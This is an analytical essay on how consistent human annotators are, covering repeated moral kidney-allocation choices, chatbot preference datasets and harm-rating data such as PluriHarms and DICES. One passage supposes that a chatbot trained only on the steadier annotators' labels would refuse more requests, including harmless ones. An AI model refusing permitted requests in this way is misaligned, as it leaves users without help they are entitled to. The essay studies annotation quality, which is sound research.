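Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They described each patient by eight features: child dependents, years of life gained from a transplant, years on the waiting list, expected working hours afterwards, drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity and the risk of rejection. Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes, and sessions were roughly two days apart. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. In two of these pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the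 other. In another two, each patient had the advantage on two features and the rest were equal. In the last two, each patient had the advantage on four features.

People might hesitate over pairs in which two features favour each patient. In one such pair, Patient A has no children and is obese, but doesn't drink and has no criminal record. Patient B has three children and a normal weight, but has a drink a day and two convictions for violent crimes. The patients are otherwise equal, and each would gain ten years of life. Depending on the pair, participants gave something other than their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and their answers were clearly more stable on the lopsided pairs than on the other four.

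These figures cover only the 404 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the checks, and only 132 of those completed all five sessions. People who return for several sessions of the same task are probably more conscientious than those who leave, so an ordinary pool of annotators may well give less stable answers.

The participants were also laypeople making hypothetical choices. A transplant doctor whose decisions affect real patients might be more consistent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite evidence that some morally irrelevant influences affect professional philosophers as well as laypeople, so professional training may not solve the problem. None of these three studies tested people who allocate organs for a living.

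Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order of the features and the side on which each patient appeared every time, to keep people from recognising the pairs. A participant who always clicked on the left would therefore seem to be choosing at random. Some of the 6 to 20 per cent may reflect the changes in layout rather than the passage of time.

### Careless answers and close calls

Random clicking can't account for much of the inconsistency in labels, though other kinds of inattention might. On the uncontroversial pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' second study, people departed from their usual answer about 1 per cent of the time. A random click lands on the unusual answer half the time, so at most about 2 per cent of answers were random clicks. If people clicked at random equally often on the controversial pairs, that would explain about one of the 12 to 14 percentage points of instability.

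Skimming is harder to rule out. A participant in the study by Keswani and colleagues could read only the first line of the description and pick whichever patient it favoured. Because the lines were in random order, this participant would depart from their usual answer one time in eight on lopsided pairs, where seven of the eight lines favour the same patient, and half the time on evenly split pairs. If people answered 40 per cent of the questions this way and were perfectly consistent on the rest, they would depart from their usual answer 5 per cent of the time on the lopsided pairs and 20 per cent on the evenly split ones, which is almost exactly the range that Keswani and colleagues observed. People's lower stability on harder pairs therefore doesn't, on its own, show that they were thinking hard.

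Response times are evidence against skimming as the cause of unstable answers. People who skim should answer quickly, but both kidney studies found that unstable answers took longer. Keswani and colleagues scaled each person's response times from 0 for the fastest to 1 for the slowest. With the difficulty of the pair held constant, stability was about eight percentage points lower at the slow end than at the fast end. This effect is modest, with a standard error of about three points.

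Consistency seems to depend on whether some features favor one patient and others favor the other, rather than on how many features differ. The lopsided pairs and the pairs with four features on each side both differ on all eight features, but people were much more consistent on the lopsided ones. They were also more consistent on the lopsided pairs than on the pairs that differed on only four features.

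To measure this more precisely, Keswani and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, using that person's choices on the pairs that weren't repeated. Adding up the weighted features gives each patient a score, and the difficulty of a pair is the gap between the two scores:

difficulty = −|Σ weight × (A's value − B's value)|

A difficulty of zero means a tie, and easier pairs have increasingly negative values. Stability fell by about four percentage points for each one-unit increase in difficulty. Boerstler and colleagues also found more instability as the two options came closer in value. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern, because someone with fixed values but slightly noisy judgments will nearly always repeat a clear choice and will often reverse a close one. Instability on hard pairs is therefore compatible with perfectly stable moral views.

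The fitted weights could make carelessness look like difficulty, though. A person who clicks at random shows no consistent preference for any feature, so their estimated weights will be near zero and every pair will look like a close call. The same problem affects the finding that people who used more features were less stable, because a random clicker's tiny weights will tend to be spread over all eight features. The comparison between lopsided and balanced pairs is better evidence, since the researchers fixed those pairs in advance and the same people answered all of them.

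This evidence makes carelessness an unlikely main cause but doesn't rule it out. A participant who answers slowly may be deliberating or may be distracted. Keswani and colleagues removed the most extreme response times, which would exclude someone who left the room but not someone who was paying partial attention. Attention checks don't rule out carelessness either, because a person's attention can change between sessions, and presumably between questions in the same session. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 68 of the 356 people who returned for the second week failed the check after passing it the week before.

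Mood, tiredness and how a question strikes someone on a given day are also possible causes, and none of the three studies measured them. They would affect close calls most, just as random noise does.

### Whether the underlying rule changes

A person's answers to repeated pairs change, but there are too few of these pairs to show whether the person has started to judge patients differently. To try to measure that, researchers fit a model to the person's choices in each of two sessions and calculate the chance-corrected agreement between the two models, called model stability. High agreement suggests that the person's rule for choosing has stayed the same.

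Boerstler and colleagues' figures indicate roughly how stable these rules are. Models fitted to one person's different sessions agreed on 79.6 per cent of predictions, and models fitted to different people agreed on 73.4 per cent. The benchmark, from simulated respondents who followed a fixed rule without error, was 88.6 per cent. The agreement between one person's sessions was therefore closer to the agreement between different people than to the benchmark.

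This comparison exaggerates the change. Different people agree on many pairs to begin with, so the 73.4 per cent baseline is high. More importantly, the simulated respondents always answered consistently. Someone with a fixed rule who sometimes flips on close calls would produce noisier data, so the models from their two sessions would agree less than 88.6 per cent of the time. Such flips must account for part of the nine-point gap, but finding out how much would take a simulation that includes them at a realistic rate. They probably also explain much of the strong correlation (0.65) that Keswani and colleagues found between response stability and model stability.

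The interval between sessions gives a better test of whether people's rules changed, because a constant level of noise shouldn't make distant sessions differ more than adjacent ones. Keswani and colleagues found that model stability fell as the interval grew, with a correlation of only −0.12. This suggests that some people's rules shifted over the roughly eight days of the study, but not by much on average.

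The researchers then split participants into four groups, using the median on each kind of stability. "Stable" and "unstable" in the table mean above and below the median, so about half the participants would count as unstable on each measure no matter how consistent everyone was.

| Answers | Fitted rule | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features and put increasing weight on the most important one |
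| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then narrowed in the same way |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and kept changing their relative weight |

The 153 people in the last row, more than a third of the sample, are the hardest to interpret. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they may have treated each case separately or answered more randomly, and note that they responded faster than the group with unstable answers and a stable rule. Carelessness is a serious possibility, and their shifting weights don't show whether they were careless, because fitting a model to random clicks would also give different weights each time.

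Instability made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on 80 per cent of each person's choices and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 0.16 higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on half of everybody's choices, pooled. The difference between the two groups was then only 0.05, but the pooled model made more errors for every group because it couldn't learn each person's particular patterns.

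These gaps in prediction accuracy between groups arise partly because the researchers had sorted people by how well a model of one session matched a model of another. People's inconsistency also limits how accurate any model can be. If someone gives their usual answer 80 per cent of the time, a model that has learned their leanings perfectly will still get a fifth of their answers wrong.

Keswani and colleagues also trained models on a single session and tested them on later ones. For the group that was unstable on both measures, in three of the four cases errors increased with the number of choices made since training, and the fourth narrowly missed statistical significance. This is further evidence that something changed over time. People's values may have changed, or they may have paid less attention as the sessions went on.

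### Which answer to train on

Suppose a participant begins by weighing dependents, criminal records and years of life gained, but by the fifth session looks only at years of life gained. Keswani and colleagues point out two plausible explanations. People often work out what they think by making choices, and the participant may have concluded that only years of life matter. The developer should then train on the later answers. Alternatively, the participant may be tired after some 300 comparisons and have settled on a shortcut, in which case the earlier answers are the better guide. The developer can't tell which explanation is right from the answers alone, because they would be the same in both cases.

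The groups with stable answers narrowed their attention in this way, perhaps as a shortcut. People who completed all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. The mismatch between these ratings and the features they actually used was largest in the groups with stable answers, who relied on few features but reported that several mattered. They probably wouldn't have reported this if they had decided on reflection that the other features were irrelevant, so a shortcut seems more likely. The evidence is weak, because the difference was on the edge of statistical significance and two other comparisons, based on rankings and written descriptions, found no clear difference between groups. Still, it illustrates that the most consistent annotators aren't necessarily the ones whose labels best match their stated principles.

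Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue for using neither answer. Two incompatible judgments of the same act in the same circumstances can't both be correct, and without an independent way to tell which is right, there is no good reason to trust either, much as when two equally competent people disagree. The argument is strongest when someone has given exactly two answers. If they have chosen Patient A eight times out of ten, the majority is a reasonable estimate of what they think, and the two exceptions look like noise. The strength of the argument also depends on what the labels are for. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that nobody has established how much stability is enough, but they argue that the standard should rise with how serious a mistake would be, and mistakes about who gets a kidney are among the most serious.

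Developers can handle changed answers in several ways, depending on why the answers changed. Giving recent answers more weight works if people have genuinely changed their minds, but if they are tired, the model would learn the shortcut they took. Training methods that tolerate noisy labels suit random wavering, but might treat a real change of view as error. If people haven't yet formed a view, the developer could keep asking until their answers settle. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which remedy applies and that researchers should also ask people for their reasons. Researchers could also repeat the early questions after a long rest, when fatigue should have worn off but a settled view should remain.

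Asking more questions can produce less consistent answers if an algorithm picks the questions. In active learning, the algorithm selects the questions it estimates will be most informative, which are often those where its current model can't predict the answer. Those tend to be close calls, on which people are least consistent. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, found in simulations that active learning can still work if instability is relatively small and the model can approximately represent the person's preferences. They recommend using it cautiously.

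A developer who wants a policy for a whole population may care only about the overall split, not about individuals' answers. Wavering affects the split less, provided that people waver independently. If 400 people each depart from their usual answer a fifth of the time, the share choosing Patient A would typically differ by only about three percentage points between two collections. But wavering also pulls the share towards a half. If 90 per cent of people usually choose Patient A, the recorded share will be close to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74 per cent, in every collection. A Bradley-Terry model trained on those labels would put the gap between the patients' scores at about 1.0, whereas the participants' usual answers imply a gap of 2.2.

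## The same people rating the same model responses again

Retests of chatbot judgments are rarer than retests of kidney choices. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets because each contains similar prompts that the same annotator had rated. PluriHarms has no exact repeats, and those in PRISM seem accidental, such as an annotator typing "Hello" in more than one conversation. Two other studies from 2026 planned their repeats, but both are small.

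### Ten people, three days later

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers, one with access to nine stored facts about the participant and one without. One participant had asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over a few evenings. The answer written without the stored facts gave general advice and asked what "them" meant. The other treated "them" as a film trilogy mentioned in those facts and suggested watching one film a night. The participant marked the second answer "slightly better".

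Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices:

| First judgment | Preferred the same response again | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula for proportions, which treats the 75 comparisons as independent. The comparisons aren't independent, because each person made seven or eight of them on average and some people are probably more consistent than others. If differences between people accounted for a tenth of the variation, the overall interval would widen to about 53 to 80 per cent.

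Raters repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. But with so few comparisons, a gap of 15 points or more in either direction would arise about one time in six even if strength made no difference. A study would need around 150 comparisons of each kind to detect a gap of this size reliably.

Participants answered "about the same" in 18 per cent of the judgments that the researchers kept from the main study. Someone who gave that answer 18 per cent of the time and otherwise picked a response at random would choose the one they originally preferred in 41 per cent of repeats. Participants repeated their slight preferences more often than that, but the uncertainty interval for their rate extends down to 41 per cent, so these preferences may have been little better than guesses.

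Based on 29 repeated comparisons, the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the "much better" pairs, which left 291 of 673 strict preferences. About a quarter of the labels they kept would still change on a retest.

The resulting model correctly predicted 72.8 per cent of the strong preferences of people outside its training data, which the researchers describe as approaching the retest rate of 73.9 per cent. A model might be able to exceed that rate, depending on why participants' answers change, which a single retest can't show. If participants waver a little on every pair, a model that has learned their leanings could be right about 85 per cent of the time. If they have firm views on some pairs and guess on the rest, no model could do better than 74 per cent.

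The researchers also had a language model screen 100 pairs for each participant and keep the 15 in which the memories made the most substantial difference. Responses that differ more should be easier to choose between, so choices between ordinary pairs of chatbot answers might well be less stable. But the participants were judging answers to their own questions, and they may have cared more than hired annotators judging answers to a stranger's questions.

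### Judging how alike two responses are

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, eight annotators rated the similarity of pairs of responses from 1 to 5. They judged overall similarity first, then meaning and form separately a day later. In each round, every annotator saw three of the pairs again, with left and right swapped and at least 12 items in between. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no rating changed by more than one point.

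These repeat ratings are clearly steadier than those in the preference retest. An exact match on a five-point scale is harder to get by chance than a match on which response is better. Different annotators rating the same pair were more than one point apart in 16 to 22 per cent of comparisons, so the steadiness isn't simply due to everyone using a narrow part of the scale. Still, 24 repeats are very few. Even if people changed their rating by two points or more 12 per cent of the time, a set of 24 repeats would show no such change about one time in 20.

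Similarity judgments may be easier to repeat than choices of a favourite. Annotators disagreed with each other much more about meaning (an alpha of 0.33) than about form (0.61), but they repeated their own ratings equally often for both. Each annotator may have consistently applied a personal standard for what counts as the same meaning, like the people in the divided pool.

But the interval differed too. The two rounds contained more than 80 items and took about an hour, so a repeat could appear within ten minutes of the original, when annotators might remember their rating. Swapping the sides was also an easier test than it would be for preferences, because two texts are equally similar in either order. Researchers would have to give both tasks to the same people, with the same interval, to find out how much the task matters.

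### Similar prompts, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues had many more ratings but few exact repeats, so they looked for similar prompts that the same annotator had rated. They found these using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent pairs made up 136 of 683 (19.9 per cent) in PRISM, where people scored chatbots' answers, and 240 of 673 (35.7 per cent) in PluriHarms, where people scored how harmful prompts were.

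The paper also reports that the median annotator was inconsistent on 36.7 per cent of their pairs in PluriHarms and on 56.4 per cent in PRISM. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is routine rather than limited to a few bad annotators. The PRISM median is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 19.9 per cent. The appendix suggests that the two figures come from different sets of pairs, since one of its robustness checks uses the same similarity threshold but covers 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9 per cent are inconsistent. The gap could also arise if a minority of very consistent annotators supplied most of the pairs, but that explanation is less simple.

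The paper's average score difference for PRISM, 23.7 points, probably also comes from the larger set. In the smaller set, four fifths of the pairs differ by less than 15 points. The other 136 pairs would need to differ by about 59 points on average to produce an overall mean of 23.7, but the 44 exact repeats among them differ by only 35.

Most pairs in the larger set are probably not repeats. Even in the smaller set, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs have identical prompts, but only 65 have identical answers. Someone who scores two different answers to the same question 20 points apart has expressed a preference, as the developer asked. In the larger set, the share of inconsistent pairs stays between 54 and 55 per cent whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical, which is what we would expect if differences between the answers, rather than the prompts, caused the differences in scores.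 The 56.4 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence that a typical annotator contradicts themselves more than half the time.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It covers only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves consider just three of the pairs equivalent. In the other four, one prompt is worse. For example, one asks what makes children under 12 trust a stranger online, and its partner asks the same about teenagers of 14 to 16. An annotator who gives the first a much higher harm rating has noticed the difference. The appendix gives enough detail to break down the 240 cases:

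| How the annotator rated the two prompts | Cases |
|---|---|
| Equivalent prompts, more than 15 points apart | 82 |
| The worse prompt more than 15 points higher | 106 |
| The milder prompt more than 15 points higher | 31 |
| Remainder, presumably exactly 15 points apart | 21 |

At least 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies are ratings in the direction Ghafouri and colleagues expected. The equivalent prompts are a fairer test, and on these annotators' two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29 per cent of cases and by more than 30 points in 17 per cent.

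In the most extreme case, one annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override the nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to "maximize reactor power output" by manipulating boron levels and suppressing the automatic shutdown. An engineer would see the same danger in both, but a layperson might take the second for a question about efficiency. Other annotators also rated the second request as less harmful, with an average of 65 against 80 for the first. Almost as many annotators gave very different ratings to two similar questions about finding weaknesses in an app, but the average ratings were 48 and 49. Averaging over many annotators would therefore remove the problem for the app questions but not for the reactor requests, where the wording shifted people's ratings in the same direction. One researcher decided which prompts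 were equivalent. Controlled changes of wording would be a better way to measure such effects.

### Sorting 44 contradictions

Some PRISM annotators scored the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt more than once, so the responses being compared are identical. In 44 pairs of these repeats, the two scores were at least 15 points apart. One annotator saw the chatbot reply to "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

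Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 pairs by their likely cause:

| Category | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 89 and 15 for an accurate explanation of whether one can bury a geocache |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artifact, such as misreading | 4 | 47 and 1 for a reply that merely repeated the prompt |
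| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing that insurrectionists can't be good people |

The researchers picked these pairs because the scores differed, so the table doesn't show how often people contradict themselves. They acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent answers. Calculating a retest rate from the 44 cases would require knowing how many identical answers received similar scores.

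The categories also depend on the coders' interpretation. They classified all 18 contradictions about greetings and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight about factual answers, but none of the 18 about opinions, values or tasks. The paper presents this pattern as evidence that the taxonomy captures real distinctions, but the pattern arose partly because the coders considered the content when assigning categories.

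The scores alone also don't show which category applies. The annotator who gave the greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have had no view of it, may have moved the slider carelessly, or may have been comparing it with the other replies on the screen, in which case the same greeting could be the best of one set and the worst of another. This annotator alone accounts for three of the 44 pairs, since three different scores make three pairs.

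Each category calls for a different remedy. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or downweight non-attitudes, improve how constructed preferences are elicited, repair a faulty instrument or screen its users, and train on genuine preferences. If the greeting scores were really careless answers from a rater with sound views on other matters, excluding greetings would leave that rater's other careless answers in the data.

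### Do inconsistent annotators see less harm?

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency changes what a model would learn. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Across individuals, inconsistency correlated with average harm rating at −0.65. Random noise alone would not be expected to lower the ratings, so the researchers conclude that the inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness.

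This conclusion depends on how they measured inconsistency. Since PluriHarms has no repeats, they grouped prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally many of that person's ratings drawn at random

A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within the theme as across all prompts, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in severity. Suppose there are nine prompts, with a mild, a middling and a severe one on each of violence, weapons and banking. One annotator judges by topic and gives 90 to everything about violence or weapons and 10 to everything about banking. Another judges each request on its details and gives 20, 50 and 80 within every topic. The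 first annotator has a ratio of zero and an average rating of 63, while the second has a ratio above 1 and an average of 50. The second therefore looks less consistent and 13 points more permissive, although each might repeat their own ratings exactly next month.

The paper's statistical model of the ratio is compatible with this explanation. Differences between themes account for about half of the variation in the ratio, while differences between annotators account for only about 11 per cent. Demographic and psychological traits predict almost none of it. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that developers can't screen out inconsistent people in advance. The figures also suggest that the ratio depends more on which prompts happen to share a theme than on who rates them.

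To test the effect of filtering, the researchers simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and taking the majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper's headline figure is that removing inconsistent annotators flips 18.6 per cent of verdicts. That would match either 17 flips among about 91 prompts or all 28 flips among 150. In the second case, removing the inconsistent annotators would have changed only about 11 per cent of verdicts.

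Some of these flips would probably have happened even if the researchers had removed half the annotators at random, because removing any half can change the majority when annotators are almost evenly split. The simulation doesn't include that comparison. Some of the flips are still likely to be systematic, because the 13-point difference would push many borderline prompts over the threshold.

Even if the less consistent annotators really contradict themselves more, their lower ratings needn't be wrong. The steadier group could be better at recognising harm, or it could be applying a blanket rule to sensitive topics. A chatbot trained only on the steadier group's labels would presumably refuse more requests, including some harmless ones. To decide between the groups, a developer would need an outside standard, such as experts' estimates of what an answer would enable someone to do. Ghafouri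 and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency improves a reward model.

### Two objections

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the objection that the contradictions come from inattention and that clearer tasks and better screening would fix them. They point to attention checks, and say that the contradictions depend on wording and content, whereas disengaged annotators should be inconsistent on everything.

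PluriHarms offers some support for this. One of its equivalent pairs is about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, which hardly anyone considers harmful. Only 5 per cent of annotators rated the two versions more than 30 points apart, and random clicks on about 4 per cent of ratings would be enough to produce that. On the reactor and app prompts, 24 and 22 per cent of annotators had differences that large, and the same rate of random clicking would explain only three or four percentage points of each figure. As in the kidney studies, random clicking therefore isn't the main cause. Skimming could be, because a quick glance is enough to see that a question about someone's degree is harmless but not to understand a request about boron. In PRISM the link with content is weaker evidence, since greetings are where a bored annotator would stop paying attention.

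The other objection is that developers can already handle noisy labels by extending the Bradley-Terry model, for instance with a separate reliability for each annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but argue that a single noise scale can't distinguish an answer that reflects no preference from one that depends on the wording. They add that a standard noise model handles errors biased towards permissiveness especially badly.

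Their first reply is the better one. A noise model could account for a general leaning towards permissiveness by estimating how strict each annotator is. But if every annotator labels every item only once, even an elaborate model has to infer from other people and other items whether an annotator would give the same label again. Choosing a different noise model therefore doesn't remove the need to collect some repeat labels.

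### Learning on the job

Annotators may also change their labels because they have improved at the task. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people label AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. The annotators chose from 20 influence techniques and described the intentions, reactions and likely consequences in their own words. Each person labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, another 174 or 175 over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

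The ten experts (psychologists and communication specialists) named more consequences per dialogue the second time (3.3 instead of 2.3) and slightly more techniques (2.29 instead of 2.06). The adolescents, parents and teachers named about as many consequences as before and slightly fewer techniques (2.51 instead of 2.68). The average number of techniques across all annotators hardly changed, from 2.43 to 2.42, so the overall average doesn't show either group's change. Annotators also became faster, taking 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6.

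Markiewicz and colleagues interpret the changes as growing competence, and the annotators felt more competent and confident. The labels alone can't confirm this, because there was no answer key and agreement between annotators barely rose, from an alpha of 0.319 to 0.327. If practice had taught everyone to recognise the same techniques, agreement should have risen more. Some of the change may also have come from better instructions, since the researchers held a session after the first round to clear up misunderstandings, though they didn't discuss example dialogues.

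People can learn to identify manipulation techniques, but choosing the nicer of two chatbot answers may not be a learnable skill. Annotators who follow a long guide to what counts as helpful or harmful could still improve in a similar way. Learning should move many annotators' labels in the same direction, as with the experts' lists of consequences, whereas independent wavering moves them in both directions. A developer who finds a shift in one direction could have annotators redo their earliest items. If the labels change in both directions, it would be better to keep both the old and new labels, since replacing the old ones would only swap one noisy label for another.

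## Different annotators labelling the same items

Comparisons between annotators are more common than retests of the same annotator, because a developer only has to send the same item to more than one person. They are harder to interpret, since two people may disagree because their tastes differ or because at least one of them would have labelled the item differently on another occasion.

### Agreement in preference datasets

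*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that, in early RLHF data, agreement was 76 per cent among OpenAI's annotators and 63 per cent among Anthropic's. However, *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes Anthropic's 63 per cent as agreement between researchers and annotators, not among annotators. If each of two options is chosen equally often, the percentages correspond to kappas of 0.52 and 0.26.

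OpenAI's figure comes from a selected group of annotators. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the company screened applicants for InstructGPT by comparing their judgments with the researchers' own, with a soft cut-off of 75 per cent agreement. Anthropic let its annotators interpret the criteria for themselves, so one would expect them to agree less. But agreement was also low in some projects with prescriptive guidelines, including InstructGPT and OpenAI's earlier comparisons of summaries, according to Kirk and colleagues.

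Two later datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, include the individual labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of 10,000 pairs of responses, and in HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both responses in each of 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed both datasets in *Diverging Preferences*, treating the difference between a person's two HelpSteer2 scores as that person's preference. They measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, and found 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The public release of HelpSteer2 originally left out the samples with high disagreement, so agreement calculated from that release would have been too high.

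Later figures vary even more. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data automatically, reports that people agreed on almost 80 per cent of 300 randomly chosen samples. In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), eleven people talked to chatbots about personal topics and chose between versions of each reply. In a pilot covering seven of the 200 conversations, three other people tried to predict those choices. The best was right on 72 per cent of pairs and the worst on 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

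These last two results suggest that an annotator reading a user's conversation can be a poor substitute for the user. They don't show that emotional conversations produce less agreement, because the people in the pilot were guessing somebody else's preference, and one version of every reply was the participant's own rewrite.

### How ties and screening change the figure

A developer can get very different agreement figures from the same annotators by treating ties differently. Suppose everyone agrees on half the pairs, and the other half are so close that nobody has a preference. If the annotators have to choose, they pick at random on the close pairs, and two of them agree on 75 per cent of all pairs. Suppose instead that they can answer "tie", and each does so on a random half of the close pairs. Agreement falls to 69 per cent if ties count as a third answer, but rises to 90 per cent if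 the developer drops every pair that either annotator called a tie.

Selection can have an even larger effect. In the divided pool from the first section, where a quarter of people always choose the blunt reply and the rest always choose the warm one, two people agree 62.5 per cent of the time. If the researchers prefer warm replies and reject every applicant who doesn't, agreement rises to 100 per cent, although no individual has become more consistent. Training annotators to apply the researchers' standard could have the same effect without rejecting anyone. Researchers who report high agreement therefore need to describe who failed the screening and what the others learned.

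The share of items on which anyone dissents also depends on how many people label each item. If each annotator has a 12 per cent chance of picking the less popular response, two annotators will split on 21 per cent of items, three on 32 per cent and four on 40 per cent.

### What annotators disagree about

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by problems such as lapses of attention and unclear guidelines (noise) from disagreement that comes from annotators' beliefs and experiences (signal). Developers should fix the noise and keep the signal, but the two are hard to tell apart from a set of labels.

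Zhang and colleagues tried to do so by reading the disputed items. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs where every annotator gave a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2 diverged. The split was sharper in 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, where each response was rated "significantly" better by at least one annotator.

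They developed ten categories of cause from 100 diverging pairs per dataset, then had three researchers apply them to 50 new pairs from each:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" |
| Length | 38% | 44% | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace |
| Format | 20% | 32% | A numbered list or headings to compare two hot pots |
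| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Two nonsense-verse recipes for refried beans |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | A technical or a simpler account of Schrödinger's cat |
| Safety | 16% | 0% | Whether to list ways to physically discipline a pet |
| Limits of ability | 4% | 4% | Whether to attempt a garbled sum |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | A video game about overthrowing the US government |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% | Two ways of challenging a prejudiced question |
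| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | A faulty answer about number theory |

The percentages add up to about 160 because a pair could have several causes. In the PostgreSQL example, one response describes itself as a server and the other imitates the server's command prompt. Both are reasonable readings of the request, and a clearer request would remove the disagreement. Even with a clear request, annotators could disagree about whether a gift recommendation should run to 356 words, unless the user specified a length.

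The two datasets differ most on refusals, which are common among the disagreements in MultiPref and almost absent from those in HelpSteer2. This is probably because the prompts and responses shown to HelpSteer2's annotators included few refusals.

The chatbot's errors in the table can lead to mistakes by annotators. One person notices that an answer is wrong and marks it down, while another misses the error. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that a person's rating of correctness almost perfectly matches their overall rating. If so, annotators who disagree over a faulty answer often disagree about facts, and a developer could resolve the disagreement by checking the answer.

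Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, with over 75 per cent influenced by factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request. Their categories are sensible, but the evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks because they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators, and examined only the disputed pairs. Chatbot responses often differ in length. If 40 per cent of the undisputed pairs also had a conspicuous difference in length, a rate of 38 per cent among the disputed pairs would explain very little of the disagreement.

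The researchers didn't always agree on what caused the annotators' disagreements. Kappa for the exact set of causes was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. More importantly, they didn't have annotators label the same items twice, so some of the apparent differences in taste may just be individual annotators giving inconsistent answers.

### A hundred opinions on each conversation

Most datasets have too few labels per item to tell an even split among annotators from one odd answer. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States each label the same 350 conversations, in which someone tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They removed 19 annotators for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 labels per conversation. Just over 60 per cent of the labels were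 "safe", 33 per cent "unsafe" and 6 per cent "unsure".

Safety experts at Google also labelled the conversations, and five other experts verified each label. The experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34 per cent of conversations. In 30 per cent (about 105 conversations), the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe"; the reverse happened in 4 per cent. Adding more annotators probably wouldn't reduce the disagreement much, because chance has little effect on the majority vote of 104 people unless they are almost evenly split. The pattern suggests that the experts, who also write the guidelines for such work, applied a stricter standard. A model trained on the majority's labels would learn to treat those 105 or so conversations as safe.

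The crowd was more lenient even though the scoring rule made it easy to label a conversation "unsafe". Annotators answered 16 questions on topics such as harm, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" made their overall label "unsafe". The rule also means that occasional mistakes can lead annotators to disagree. Someone who ticked "yes" by mistake on 1 per cent of the questions, independently each time, would label 15 per cent of safe conversations as unsafe.

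Aroyo and colleagues recruited people of different ages, genders and ethnicities to see whether groups differ. Their results depend on the measure. Latine annotators agreed with each other most after correction for chance, but white annotators were the most likely to give their group's most popular answer, and multiracial annotators the least likely. This discrepancy probably reflects the kappa paradox.

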